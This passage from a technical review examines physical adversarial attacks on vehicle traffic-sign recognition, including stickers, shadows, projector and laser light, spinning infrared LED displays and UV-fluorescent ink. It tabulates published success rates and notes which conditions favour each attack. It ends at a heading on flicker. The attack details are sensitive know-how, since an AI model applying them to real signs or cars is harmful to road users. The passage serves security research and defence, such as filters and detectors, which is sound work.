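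Real signs can also be ambiguous without colour. A monochrome camera would have to tell an American roadworks diamond from a permanent warning sign by a brightness difference of about 15 per cent. A product that reads only speed limits may not need to tell them apart.

### Tests of newer cars

The first attacks on production cars used printed speed limit signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that such signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. Its method favoured lighter and darker marks over coloured ones, so we cannot tell from its success whether the car used hue.

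*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports a broader test of four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and designed each attack on two publicly available detectors. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park.

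Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the stop sign recognition of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar research models.

These results are reassuring about stickers, but they do not show whether the cars use colour, because the stickers changed hue, brightness and pattern together. The speed limit sign in the test, the American 25 mph sign, is black on white, so it has no hue for a system to use. Only the two cars that recognised stop signs could have shown any dependence on red, and the team did not test them with a grey or blue stop sign.

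Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a colour attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign has to succeed only once. If there were ten such moments with independent outcomes, a sticker that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment would hide the sign on only $0.9^{10}\approx35$ per cent of drives. A fake that works 10 per cent of the time at each moment would register on $1-0.9^{10}\approx65$ per cent of them.

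By this reasoning, accepting false colours is a more serious weakness than occasionally misreading a recoloured sign. The Mobileye tests support this, since the system registered a projection that lasted only a tenth of a second. However, memory does not explain all the failed attacks, because the stickers also failed against the fourth car, which did not keep the stop sign in memory.

Fake signs have been more successful. *MAGIC* (2024) describes an early method of prompting an image generator for a stop sign without its usual shape, colour, text or pattern. Wang and colleagues list one such attack, which its inventors had tested on a single Tesla model. The attack by Ma and colleagues, from November 2025, adds a detector that scores how strongly each picture resembles the target sign. The software uses this score to adjust the generator's inputs. A second score keeps the picture close to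 its written description, for example of a ghost or a robot.

Ma and colleagues printed the results as posters 60 centimetres square and tested them on cars from two leading brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a warning of children crossing. They drove past each poster ten times per arrangement, with the poster either ahead of the car or to one side. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The car's display showed the fake sign in 97 per cent of runs.

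The cars evidently accepted pictures that lacked some of the features people rely on, but those pictures may still have had the usual colours. For speed limits, the method can start from a picture of a genuine sign and replace only the number, which could leave a red ring in place. The team tested stop signs without their usual colour only in a computer simulation with research models, not on the road. Both this team and Wang's withheld which car gave which result, to protect the manufacturers, so nobody outside the teams can check whether the cars that were fooled had full-colour cameras or ones with mostly clear filters.

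## Do stickers, shadows and projected light mislead through colour or through brightness?

Changes in brightness alone can make some classifiers misread a sign. Black and white stickers have caused such errors, and so have shadows, even on American speed limit signs, which are black on white and have no hue. It is less clear how much colour adds, because nearly all visible attacks change hue or saturation along with brightness, and experiments seldom separate these effects.

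### Paint, light and glare

The earlier camera equation can be reduced to two factors for each colour channel $k$: the light on the sign, $e_k$, and the share that the paint reflects, $s_k$. An attacker can change either factor, or send light to the camera that bypasses the paint:

$$c'_k=(m_k e_k+p_k)\,s_k+g_k.$$

Here $m_k$ is the share of the ordinary light that a shadow or coloured filter lets through, $p_k$ is the light that a lamp or projector adds, and $g_k$ is glare, which reaches the camera without taking on the colour of the paint. A sticker or stain changes $s_k$. On an unaltered sign, $m_k$ is 1, and $p_k$ and $g_k$ are 0.

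A neutral shadow, or a lamp of the same colour as the daylight, scales all three colour channels equally. The paint's hue changes only if the channels change by different factors.

White glare adds the same amount to every channel, which lowers saturation without changing hue. If glare adds 40 levels to each channel of a dimly lit red border of (100, 15, 20), the camera records (140, 55, 60), and saturation falls from 0.85 to 0.61. Like the earlier examples, this assumes that pixel values are proportional to light.

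### Stickers that need no hue

The best-known attack on a real sign used only black and white stickers. In this white-box attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers resembling graffiti on a stop sign, photographed it from set distances and angles, and then filmed it from a moving car. LISA-CNN, a small network the team had trained on American signs, classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100 per cent of the photographs and 84.8 per cent of the video frames. Another white-box sticker attack fooled GTSRB-CNN, the team's network for German signs, in 80 per cent of stationary tests and 87.5 per cent of video frames.

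LISA-CNN classified the stop sign as a 45 mph sign, even though the stop sign was still mostly red and a 45 mph sign has no red, so whatever the network had learned about colour did not prevent the error.

The stickers would also be clearly visible in greyscale. On red paint with a luminance of 82, a white sticker with a luminance of 240 differs from the paint by 158 levels, as much as the white letters do, and a black sticker with a luminance of 20 differs by 62. But each sticker also hides some of the red, so the result does not isolate the effect of brightness. A grey sticker with the same luminance as the paint would remove the red and change almost nothing else.

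Nor does the choice of black and white show that other colours would have worked less well. These two are easy to print and look like ordinary vandalism. For attacks in colour, the method has to allow for the printer, which it does with a penalty called the non-printability score:

$$NPS=\sum_{\hat p}\prod_{p'}|\hat p-p'|.$$

For each colour $\hat p$ in the design, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the colours $p'$ that the printer can produce. The product is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly.

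Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, came closer to a test of brightness alone. Their attack adds a change $N$ to selected parts of the sign, and an optional penalty discourages differences between the three channels:

$$L_{\text{colour}}=(N_R-N_G)^2+(N_R-N_B)^2+(N_G-N_B)^2.$$

They describe this as limiting the marks to white, grey and black, which is true on a white background. On red paint with the value (200, 30, 40), adding 50 to every channel gives (250, 80, 90), a paler red with the same hue. The penalty therefore pushes the attack to keep the hue unchanged, whatever the colour of the paint.

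They made an inconspicuous attack with the penalty and a visible attack that dropped the penalty in its final stage. They printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the attack success rates for three network designs, each trained once on LISA and once on GTSRB.

| Per cent | LISA, with penalty | LISA, without | GTSRB, with penalty | GTSRB, without |
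|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of LISA-CNN | 100 | 100 | 1.71 | 39.14 |
| Design of GTSRB-CNN | 52.01 | 61.0 | 2.71 | 4.62 |
| Network that straightens its input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

LISA-CNN failed completely even when the attack had little freedom to change hue. The jump from 0 to 100 per cent in the last row may not be due to colour, because the two attacks also differed in how much of the sign they covered and how long the optimisation ran. Without the penalty, the marks for the LISA-CNN design came out in vivid colours, but the marks for the straightening network looked as if the penalty had been on. If hue had been the straightening network's weak point, an attack free to use any colour would probably have produced more colourful marks.

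LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN were also unusually easy to fool. In digital tests, Pavlitska and colleagues found five general-purpose networks less vulnerable, and two of them, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both attacks. Many later studies of shadows, leaves and projected light attacked the two older designs, so their success rates probably overstate the danger to other networks. Commercial systems may be even harder to fool, since nearly all the stickers that Wang and colleagues tested against recent cars failed.

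### Patches that match the sign

Colour can also serve to hide an attack from people. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined their patch to a narrow ring along the edge of the sign, away from the symbol, and matched its colour to the paint around it. They measured the match in CIELAB, a colour format with one lightness value, $L$, and two colour values, $a$ for green to red and $b$ for blue to yellow. Equal distances in CIELAB look about equally large to people, so the distance

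$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L)^2+(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2}$$

is a measure of visible difference. Training penalised any patch with a $\Delta E$ above 12, slightly past the point at which the paper classes a difference as clearly noticeable.

In digital tests on four networks, the highest success rates ranged from 80 to 92 per cent. The team then printed patched signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. Patches designed for GTSRB-CNN fooled it in 78.3 per cent of the photographs and fooled the other three networks in 43 to 52 per cent. All four networks had classified the printed originals correctly.

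An attack can thus succeed without giving the sign a visibly wrong colour. It may still use small variations in hue, because the colours are matched only on average over the whole ring. A patch can match the border on average while alternating between slightly redder and slightly yellower specks, or between lighter and darker ones. Ji and colleagues did not test hue and brightness variations separately.

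### Pictures, leaves and rust

*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) included plain squares as a useful control for its coloured patches. To make the coloured patches, the team started an image generator from pictures of a peacock, a dog or a bear, then optimised the pictures to lower a detector's confidence in a stop sign. They attached printed patches to a sign in front of a small test car and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds at each of five distances. The table shows how the largest patches changed that confidence, averaged over three positions on the sign.

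| Distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Three generated patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0 to −0.01 |

At the shortest distance, the generated patches lowered the detector's confidence more than the plain squares did, but a blank piece of paper produced most of the same effect. From 0.60 metres, a plain square was the most effective. The patches' colours and textures therefore added little beyond covering part of the sign. The study measured confidence, and a detector may still report the sign after a drop from 0.90 to 0.81.

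Fallen leaves of various colours can also cover a sign. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) pasted digital images of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American signs and searched for the most damaging position, size and angle. LISA-CNN misclassified 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. It classified the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with about 97 per cent confidence, whichever leaf was used.

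All five failures of the attack were on stop and yield signs. These have outlines and colours that no other American sign shares, whereas merge, pedestrian crossing and signal ahead are all diamond-shaped warnings. When a leaf covers the symbol on a diamond, the remaining shape and colour identify it only as a warning sign. However, five photographs are a small sample.

The study can't show whether a leaf's colour matters, because colour varied only with species, which also changed the leaf's shape and texture. Its edge measurements suggest a role for brightness. Leaves that fooled the network changed the average brightness of the edges in the image by 7.5 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for leaves that did not. But an oak leaf on the turn sign fooled the network with a change of only 0.1 per cent, while a maple leaf on the yield sign failed despite a change of 7.2 per cent.

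Ji and colleagues report that other attacks imitate snow or rust. The effect of rust in greyscale depends on where it is on the sign. A plausible rust colour of (120, 60, 30) has a luminance of about 74. The red border has a luminance of 82, so a rust stain there would nearly vanish in greyscale, while on a white background it would stand out by about 166 levels. A colour network's input would change in both places.

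### A shadow as a false edge

The attack in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes almost nothing except brightness. It darkens a triangular part of the sign by multiplying $L$ in CIELAB by a factor below 1 and leaving $a$ and $b$ unchanged. The attacker needs only the network's confidence scores to search for triangles that lower the score of the correct sign.

Successful attacks needed an average of 91 queries to the LISA network and 127 to the GTSRB network. The table shows the attack's success rates for shadows of different depths, and how each shadow changes a white background with a value of 240, which follows from the definition of CIELAB.

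| Share of lightness left | White of 240 becomes | Success on LISA, per cent | Success on GTSRB, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 46 | 100.00 | 97.37 |
| 0.43 | 96 | 98.23 | 90.47 |
| 0.55 | 124 | 93.18 | 84.25 |
| 0.70 | 161 | 72.71 | 66.73 |

The factor of 0.43 is the average for real shadows in a collection of photographs. In the network's input, a shadow this deep creates an edge of 144 levels across a white background, nearly as strong as the 158-level edge between that background and a fresh red border. Contrast normalisation of the kind Sermanet and LeCun used would restore much of the pattern inside the shadow but would not remove the shadow's edge.

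A shadow's position matters as much as its depth. Ordinary shadows did far less harm to the detectors in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*. That paper tested different algorithms on a different task, but the gap suggests that most shadows do limited harm and that the attack's search finds the exceptions.

The digital test does change colour somewhat. Lowering $L$ while $a$ and $b$ stay fixed turns the red (200, 30, 40) into roughly (123, 0, 0), a purer red than evenly dimming the light would give. Real shadows are slightly blue. Zhong and colleagues measured 400 photographs and found that shadow multiplied the $b$ value by 0.90 on average. Their lightness cut-off of 120 for excluding dark signs implies a scale from 0 to 255, on which a colourless pixel has a $b$ value of 128. A factor of 0.90 lowers this to 115, a small shift towards blue, as expected when the sky lights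 the shaded part.

Their physical tests are better evidence for brightness because they used American speed limit signs, which are black and white. The team used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25 mph sign outdoors and filmed it while approaching. The network misread all 220 frames, 96 per cent of them as 35 mph. The team also used a torch in a dark stairwell, where there was no blue skylight, and the network misread 95 to 100 per cent of the frames for four speed limit signs.

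The network mostly classified one of those four, the 45 mph sign, as "signal ahead". Signal-ahead signs are yellow diamonds, but the sign in the stairwell was a white rectangle. Unless the torch was strongly yellow, the picture did not contain the usual colour of the sign the network reported.

The shadow attack needs one strong light source, because other lamps fill in the shadow. Outdoors, the shadow also moves with the sun. In a simulation with eight German speed limit signs, the misreading lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes.

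### Spots of sunlight and torchlight

A bright spot differs from a shadow in more than lightness. In 2024, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* that changing lightness alone cannot reproduce how real light changes the saturation of a sign's red areas and reflects off its black ones. Glare would produce both effects, because a glossy surface reflects some light before it reaches the pigment. The team therefore trained a network on pairs of pictures, with and without a light spot, to predict how a spot would look on a given sign.

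The attack then searched for the most damaging position for a circular spot. With 120 queries, it fooled four networks on 61 to 82 per cent of bright images and 87 to 99 per cent of dark ones. More queries raised the rate above 70 per cent in every case. Hsiao and colleagues call the dark images night scenes, although those from GTSRB are dim daytime pictures. The same lamp changes the pixels by a larger factor on a dim sign, which may partly explain the higher rates on dark images. Hsiao and colleagues point to the lack of night images in GTSRB's training data.

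The shape of the spot strongly affected the success rate. On LISA images, circles succeeded 63 per cent of the time and triangles 30 per cent, with the same simulated light and the same number of queries. This difference would be surprising if success depended mainly on the colour of the light. But a circle has fewer values to search, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

On a university campus, the team used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto four real signs by day and lit them with a torch at night. The classifier misread all four under both conditions. It classified "general caution" as "right of way at the next intersection", with 62 per cent confidence by day and 99 per cent at night. Both are red-bordered triangles in the German system, so the network chose the right type of sign but the wrong symbol.

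A car's own headlights can also supply the light. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper, describes retroreflective patches that send headlight beams back towards the car and so disturb the camera image mainly at night. In the equation above, the patches change $s_k$, but only for light that comes from the direction of the camera.

### Why the paint limits projected colours

A sign's paint limits the colours an attacker can produce with a projector, because it reflects a certain fraction of each colour in the projected light, just as it does with daylight. Suppose a sign stands in dim light, in which a camera records white paint as (120, 120, 120), and a projector doubles either the green or the red light falling on the sign.

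| Surface | Dim light only | With added green | With added red | Luminance in the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 240, 120 | 240, 120, 120 | 120, 190, 156 |
| Red | 100, 15, 20 | 100, 30, 20 | 200, 15, 20 | 41, 50, 71 |
| Black | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 10 | 20, 10, 10 | 10, 16, 13 |

The green light turns white paint vivid green but leaves red paint red, because red paint absorbs most of the green. The projector would have to supply 5.7 times as much green light as the surroundings do to raise the red paint's green value from 15 to 100, which would make it look yellow.

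A projector can make a sign's red paint look yellow only in fairly dim places. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) estimate in *SLAP* that a 2,000-lumen projector gives 2,000 lux over one square metre, while ambient light is about 500 lux in an office and 18,000 lux on a sunny day. If the projector's light and the ambient light are similarly white, the red paint would turn yellow only below about 350 lux. In full sun, the projector would brighten the sign by only 11 per cent. A narrower beam or a stronger projector would raise these limits in proportion.

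Lovisotto and colleagues observed this restriction. They write that a patch can be black or white, but most projections on a stop sign look reddish. They therefore projected a set of test colours onto a sign, recorded what the camera registered, and limited the attack to the colours that were possible. In dim conditions, their projections kept detectors from finding a stop sign in over 99 per cent of video frames, even though the red areas could take on only a narrow range of colours. The white letters and border can take on any hue.

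Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, put the same physics into a matrix. For each pixel, the camera records

$$\mathbf g=V\mathbf z+\mathbf b,$$

where $\mathbf z$ holds the projector's red, green and blue light, and $\mathbf b$ is what the camera would record without the projector. $V$ is a three-by-three matrix that varies from pixel to pixel. Its diagonal entries correspond to $s_k$ in the simpler equation, and the others allow for overlap between channels, such as green light that also registers as red.

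Attacks succeed less often when they ignore these local differences. When the team tried to make a classifier mistake a real book for 15 other things, their method succeeded 10 times, while an earlier method that used a single colour correction for the whole scene succeeded 3 times. On four other household objects, their method succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts: all 16 on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Shiny objects are difficult to attack because they reflect the projector's light as glare, and a bright red shirt is difficult because its red channel is already close to the maximum.

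Gnanasambandam and colleagues also projected a pattern onto a metal stop sign outdoors, and a classifier then read the sign as a speed limit of 30. Another projected pattern still worked when they moved the camera by 30 degrees and changed its sensitivity, but it failed at the highest sensitivity, where many pixels reached their maximum value. They report that uniform light leaves most classifiers' answers unchanged, so the pattern was essential to the attack. However, they did not compare coloured patterns with grey ones of the same brightness.

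The colour of a sign's paint does not limit light that reaches the camera without reflecting off the sign. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which describes an attack using a flickering LED near the sign, notes that a laser aimed into the camera lens can draw coloured stripes across the picture. These stripes belong to the glare term, so green ones can appear on a red sign. However, a laser gives the attacker less control. Gnanasambandam and colleagues point out that an attacker with a laser beam cannot choose which wrong answer the system gives, and that the change to the picture has practically no upper limit.

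Filters, by contrast, can only remove light. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera rather than the sign. A translucent red dot darkens green and blue wherever it falls in the picture. It could tint a white background red but could not turn a red border green, because the border sends almost no green light to the camera.

Visible projections are also conspicuous, which is one reason *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, NDSS 2026) uses light outside the visible range.

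### How the attacks would carry over to greyscale

None of the experiments on shadows by Zhong and colleagues, on edge patches by Ji and colleagues, on generated patches by D'Urso and colleagues or on leaves by Etim included a greyscale network. Neither did the main experiments on light spots by Hsiao and colleagues or the sticker comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from Hosseini and colleagues, whose greyscale network failed on negative images, so such a network is certainly not immune to changes in brightness.

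The luminance calculations suggest that black and white stickers and neutral shadows would remain almost as strong in the input to a greyscale network, while coloured light would be somewhat weaker. The green projection in the example changes the luminance of the red paint by only 9 levels but that of the white paint by 70, so a pattern on white letters would still be visible. Only a change of hue at nearly constant brightness, such as rust on red paint, would mostly disappear.

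A fair experiment would have to rerun the attacker's search against the greyscale network. A shadow or sticker found by searching against a colour network may fail on a greyscale one merely because the two networks have different weaknesses, and a new search might soon find another that works.

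## How can light that drivers cannot see change the colours a camera records?

A camera sensor detects some light that the human eye cannot, and it registers flicker too fast for the eye to follow. A sign can therefore look normal to a driver but discoloured in the camera image. Near-infrared light can tint the recorded sign red or purple, and a fast-flickering lamp can cover it with coloured stripes. An ultraviolet lamp can make transparent ink on a sign glow, although drivers can see the glow. All these attacks have caused errors in research models, but they weaken as the surrounding light gets brighter.

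### Infrared as a false colour

The eye stops responding to light at a wavelength of about 760 to 780 nanometres, while silicon sensors respond up to about 1,000. The camera equation therefore has a part that the driver never sees:

$$c_k=\int_{\text{visible}} E\,S\,Q_k\,d\lambda+\int_{780}^{1000} E\,S\,Q_k\,d\lambda.$$

Infrared produces a false colour because the camera's red, green and blue filters let through different amounts of it. If they all let through the same amount, it would add only grey light. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, NDSS 2024) reports that the false colour is usually purple, magenta or orange, depending on the camera. A monochrome camera would record the infrared only as extra brightness.

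Most ordinary cameras have a cutoff filter that blocks infrared before it reaches the sensor. Some car cameras lack this filter because infrared helps them in the dark. Zimmer and colleagues add that the filter costs money and can make lane markings harder to detect.

It is unclear how many cars lack the filter. Sato and colleagues believe the Tesla Model 3 lacks it, but note that manufacturers seldom disclose this. Zimmer and colleagues also list systems from Mobileye and Mercedes as sensitive to infrared. By contrast, *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that most commercial cameras have the filter.

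Infrared changes brightness as well as colour. Zimmer and colleagues photographed signs with and without an infrared lamp and found that the red channel rose most. They model the new value of each channel as

$$c'_k=c_k+\rho_k\,c_R,$$

where $c_R$ is the red value without the lamp and $\rho_k$ is a measured factor that shrinks as the ambient light grows. The table applies the formula to four paints in dim light, with illustrative factors of 0.5 for red and 0.2 for green and blue.

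| Surface | Without infrared | With infrared | Luminance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 120, 120, 120 | 180, 144, 144 | 120, 155 |
| Red | 100, 15, 20 | 150, 35, 40 | 41, 70 |
| Blue | 0, 45, 90 | 0, 45, 90 | 37, 37 |
| Black | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 12, 12 | 10, 13 |

White paint turns pink and gets brighter. Red paint gets much brighter, but its hue shifts by only about one degree. A greyscale recogniser would therefore register much of the change. The result for blue is less certain because the formula assumes that a paint reflects infrared in proportion to red light, which may not be true of real blue paints.

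The attack by Zimmer and colleagues shines infrared light through a printed film onto a sign. In the camera's image, the film's pattern leaves small squares in their normal colour while the infrared light tints the rest of the sign. In simulation, a GTSRB classifier misread lower speed limits as the highest one in up to 99.9 per cent of cases. It misread a stop sign as a speed limit in at most 76 per cent of cases, and in 15 per cent or less under the brightest simulated conditions.

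Zimmer and colleagues suggest that stop signs are harder because they look so different from speed limit signs. They also built a detector that divides the image into regions and looks for traces of the attack, with an F1 score of up to 0.99.

### Laser spots on a sign

Sato and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at a sign, and the camera recorded a coloured spot that a driver could not see. Indoors, the attacks fooled every model tested at the settings for which each attack was designed. The spot's position mattered, since randomly placed spots made stop sign classifiers fail at most 20 per cent of the time.

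The colour of the sign also made a difference. The team designed attacks for a room lit at 100 lux and then changed the lighting. The attack on a white speed limit sign succeeded every time from 50 to 300 lux, while the success rate on a red stop sign dropped sharply above 230 lux. Sato and colleagues attribute this drop to the spot's weaker contrast with red paint. The same explanation would fit their tests on networks they had not designed the attacks for. In those tests, the speed limit attack succeeded in all six combinations of network and training data, and the stop sign attack in only one.

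Outdoors, the team filmed the signs from a car approaching from 12 metres away at 5 to 13 km/h. A GTSRB classifier misread the stop sign in 85 to 99 per cent of frames at night and 80 to 88 per cent by day. Two classifiers trained on American signs misread the speed limit sign in at least 99 per cent of frames. Daylight weakens the stop sign attack more than these figures show, because the team used a stronger beam by day. The team also ran the daytime tests at about 980 lux, far below full sun, and Sato and colleagues do not expect the attack to work in strong sunshine without a more hazardous laser.

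Software can detect laser light by its speckle, the fine bright and dark grains that form when waves reflected off a rough surface interfere. The team's detector searches for the expected false colour and then checks for speckle. It found 96 per cent of attacks by day and 92 per cent at night, but raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of normal images by day and 6.7 per cent at night. The night rate, 5 of 75 images, is high for a car that passes many signs an hour. The detector also needs the range of false colours for each camera model, and it would probably miss infrared from ordinary lamps, which do not produce the same speckle.

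### A rotating infrared display

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used ordinary infrared LEDs instead of a laser and mounted them on spinning blades in front of a sign. If the camera's exposure lasts at least one full turn, the moving lights merge into a bright disc in the image. To a person, the spinning blades look almost transparent. In bright daylight the exposure is too short to capture a full turn, so the attack works mainly at dusk, dawn and night.

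This light goes straight from the LEDs to the camera, so the colour of the paint does not limit it.

The team filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign with a camera that had no cutoff filter. The table gives the share of frames that two GTSRB networks misread when a disc 30 centimetres across was lit. In each pair, the first number is from indoor daytime tests and the second from night tests with car headlights.

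| Per cent misread, day and night | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt-Small | 41, 73 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 30 km/h sign, ResNet-50 | 3, 100 | 77, 100 | 100, 100 | 56, 100 |
| 30 km/h sign, ConvNeXt-Small | 4, 88 | 84, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

With the LEDs off and the blades still turning, both networks classified every frame correctly, so the light caused the errors.

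The attack was usually weakest at close range. Kühr and colleagues ran the stop sign images through ten more models. At 5 metres, the disc never fooled eight of them and fooled the other two in fewer than 10 per cent of frames. At 20 metres, it fooled eight of the ten in every frame. This may be because the glare around a bright lamp covers a larger share of a small, distant sign, although the disc itself covers the same share at any distance. A car that reads the sign correctly only at 5 metres would have little time to react.

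The disc's position also mattered. When it was moved to cover part of the letter S on the stop sign, ResNet-50 misread 1 per cent of frames at 5 metres and 5 per cent at 10 metres, but still misread all of them at 20 metres. In a car park, with a smaller display and a car moving at up to 10 km/h, the share of misread frames ranged from 23 to 98 per cent across seven models and five drives.

### Hue or brightness?

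In the daytime tests, both networks most often read the stop sign with the full disc as "no vehicles", which in the German system is a red ring around an empty white centre. The infrared disc is so bright that its middle reaches the maximum in all three channels and appears white, leaving a white area surrounded by red on a red sign. Extra brightness could therefore cause this misreading without any false tint.

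Kühr and colleagues also built a version with visible LEDs, which gives better evidence about hue. They placed the disc in front of a stop sign and lit it in six colours, each at three brightness levels. The ranges in the table cover these three levels.

| Colour of disc | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, cyan or magenta | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Red | 0 | 42–99 | 0–1 | 100 |
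| Green | 0 | 36–91 | 0–8 | 0–78 |
| Yellow | 0 | 6–27 | 0 | 0–60 |

The three colours that always worked all contain blue light, and the other three contain none. Blue is absent from a normal stop sign, so it may have pushed the classifier towards other types of sign. Luminance does not explain the pattern. Blue has the smallest weight in the luminance formula, at 0.114, yet the blue disc worked every time. Yellow light, which combines red and green for a total weight of 0.886, was the least effective.

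This is among the clearest signs of a hue effect in any physical attack on traffic signs, but the comparison was not controlled. The LEDs of different colours may have differed in strength, and the test used only one sign. Still, the camera records infrared as magenta, one of the colours that always worked, so the false tint may add to the effect of brightness in the infrared version.

### What a cutoff filter costs

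Kühr and colleagues filmed the rotating display using the same sensor with and without an infrared cutoff filter. Both networks misread every frame recorded without the filter but classified every frame correctly when it was in place, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent. The filter should work equally well against infrared lasers and lamps, whichever recognition model the car uses.

The drawback of a filter is that it blocks infrared light that the camera's designers wanted it to use at night. None of these studies measures how many pedestrians or lane markings a car would miss as a result. It may also be impractical to refit cars already on the road. Zimmer and colleagues mention newer sensors that are supposed to record colours as accurately as a filtered camera while still responding to infrared at night. Such a sensor might protect a car by day, but these attacks work best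 in the dark, when the sensor would still respond to infrared.

Software can also look for the false tint. In this camera's images, the disc's white centre has a magenta rim, where more pixels are near the maximum in red and blue than in green. Kühr and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such rims and tested it on more than 180,000 images. It raised two false alarms on about 27,000 normal images, but it found between 55 and 99 per cent of the attacks, depending on the test. A camera with different colour filters would need a different detection rule.

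### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Fluorescent ink absorbs invisible ultraviolet light, loses part of the energy, and emits the rest as visible light, which has a longer wavelength. *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses an ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. An attacker can therefore mark a sign in advance and switch on the lamp only when a chosen car approaches.

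Drivers cannot see the ultraviolet beam, but they can see the glow it produces. In some tests in the earlier version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, the glowing mark was a disc 28 centimetres across on a sign 60 centimetres wide. The attack is therefore hard to notice beforehand, but an attentive driver could notice it during the attack. An infrared cutoff filter does not stop it, because the glow that the camera records is ordinary visible light.

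To choose the marks, the team simulated them as coloured circles. Each has a position, a radius, a colour $\gamma$ and an opacity $\alpha$, and changes a pixel $x$ to

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\gamma.$$

The software then brightens the whole sign slightly and the inked area more, to imitate the lamp. A search tries many combinations of these settings and keeps those that most reduce the score for the correct answer.

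Under the formula, the same ink can change mainly hue on one paint and mainly brightness on another. With an opacity of 0.8, and before the brightening step, a yellow mark of (255, 255, 0) turns a white background of (240, 240, 240) into (252, 252, 48). Luminance falls only from 240 to 229, so the mark would barely change a greyscale network's input. On the red paint (200, 30, 40), the same mark gives (244, 210, 8), and luminance rises from 82 to 197.

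However, real ink adds light without removing the blue light that white paint reflects, so the strong yellow on white is realistic only when the glow is much brighter than the ambient light.

Yuan and colleagues compared 27 colours in simulation. Pale blue worked best against a small convolutional network, and yellow worked best against ResNet-50. Black, which no glowing ink can produce, was least effective against both. The colours differed in luminance as well as hue, so the ranking does not separate their effects.

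For the physical tests, the team recorded video with the front cameras of a Tesla Model Y and ran it through research models on a computer. They did not test Tesla's own recognition system. The table shows how success depended on ambient light.

| Ambient light, lux | Blank sign detected as a sign (YOLOv3) | Real sign hidden (YOLOv3) | Sign misclassified (ResNet-50) | Sign misclassified (MobileNet v2) |
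|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.3 | 91.6 | 100 | 98.9 |
| 500 | 98.7 | 83.6 | 99.4 | 95.4 |
| 1,000 | 95.2 | 69.2 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| 2,000 | 94.1 | 53.8 | 90.6 | 85.9 |
| 3,000 | 89.6 | 31.5 | 84.1 | 74.6 |

Hiding a sign became much harder as the light increased, but creating a false sign on a blank panel remained easy, probably because there was no real sign to interfere with the glowing outline. Success also fell with speed. On YOLOv3, the success rate for false signs dropped from 98 per cent at a standstill to 83 per cent at 15 km/h.

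Yuan and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded at least 96.72 per cent of the time against five software defences. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because at least two of the defences had damaged the classifiers. After adversarial training, all but one of the networks were less than 40 per cent accurate. Yuan and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's reading with a detailed map, which would catch a false stop sign but could not check a sign newer than the map. *FIGhost* (2025) uses the same kind of ink to trigger a flaw that an attacker planted in the recogniser during training.

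### Flicker that becomes coloured stripes

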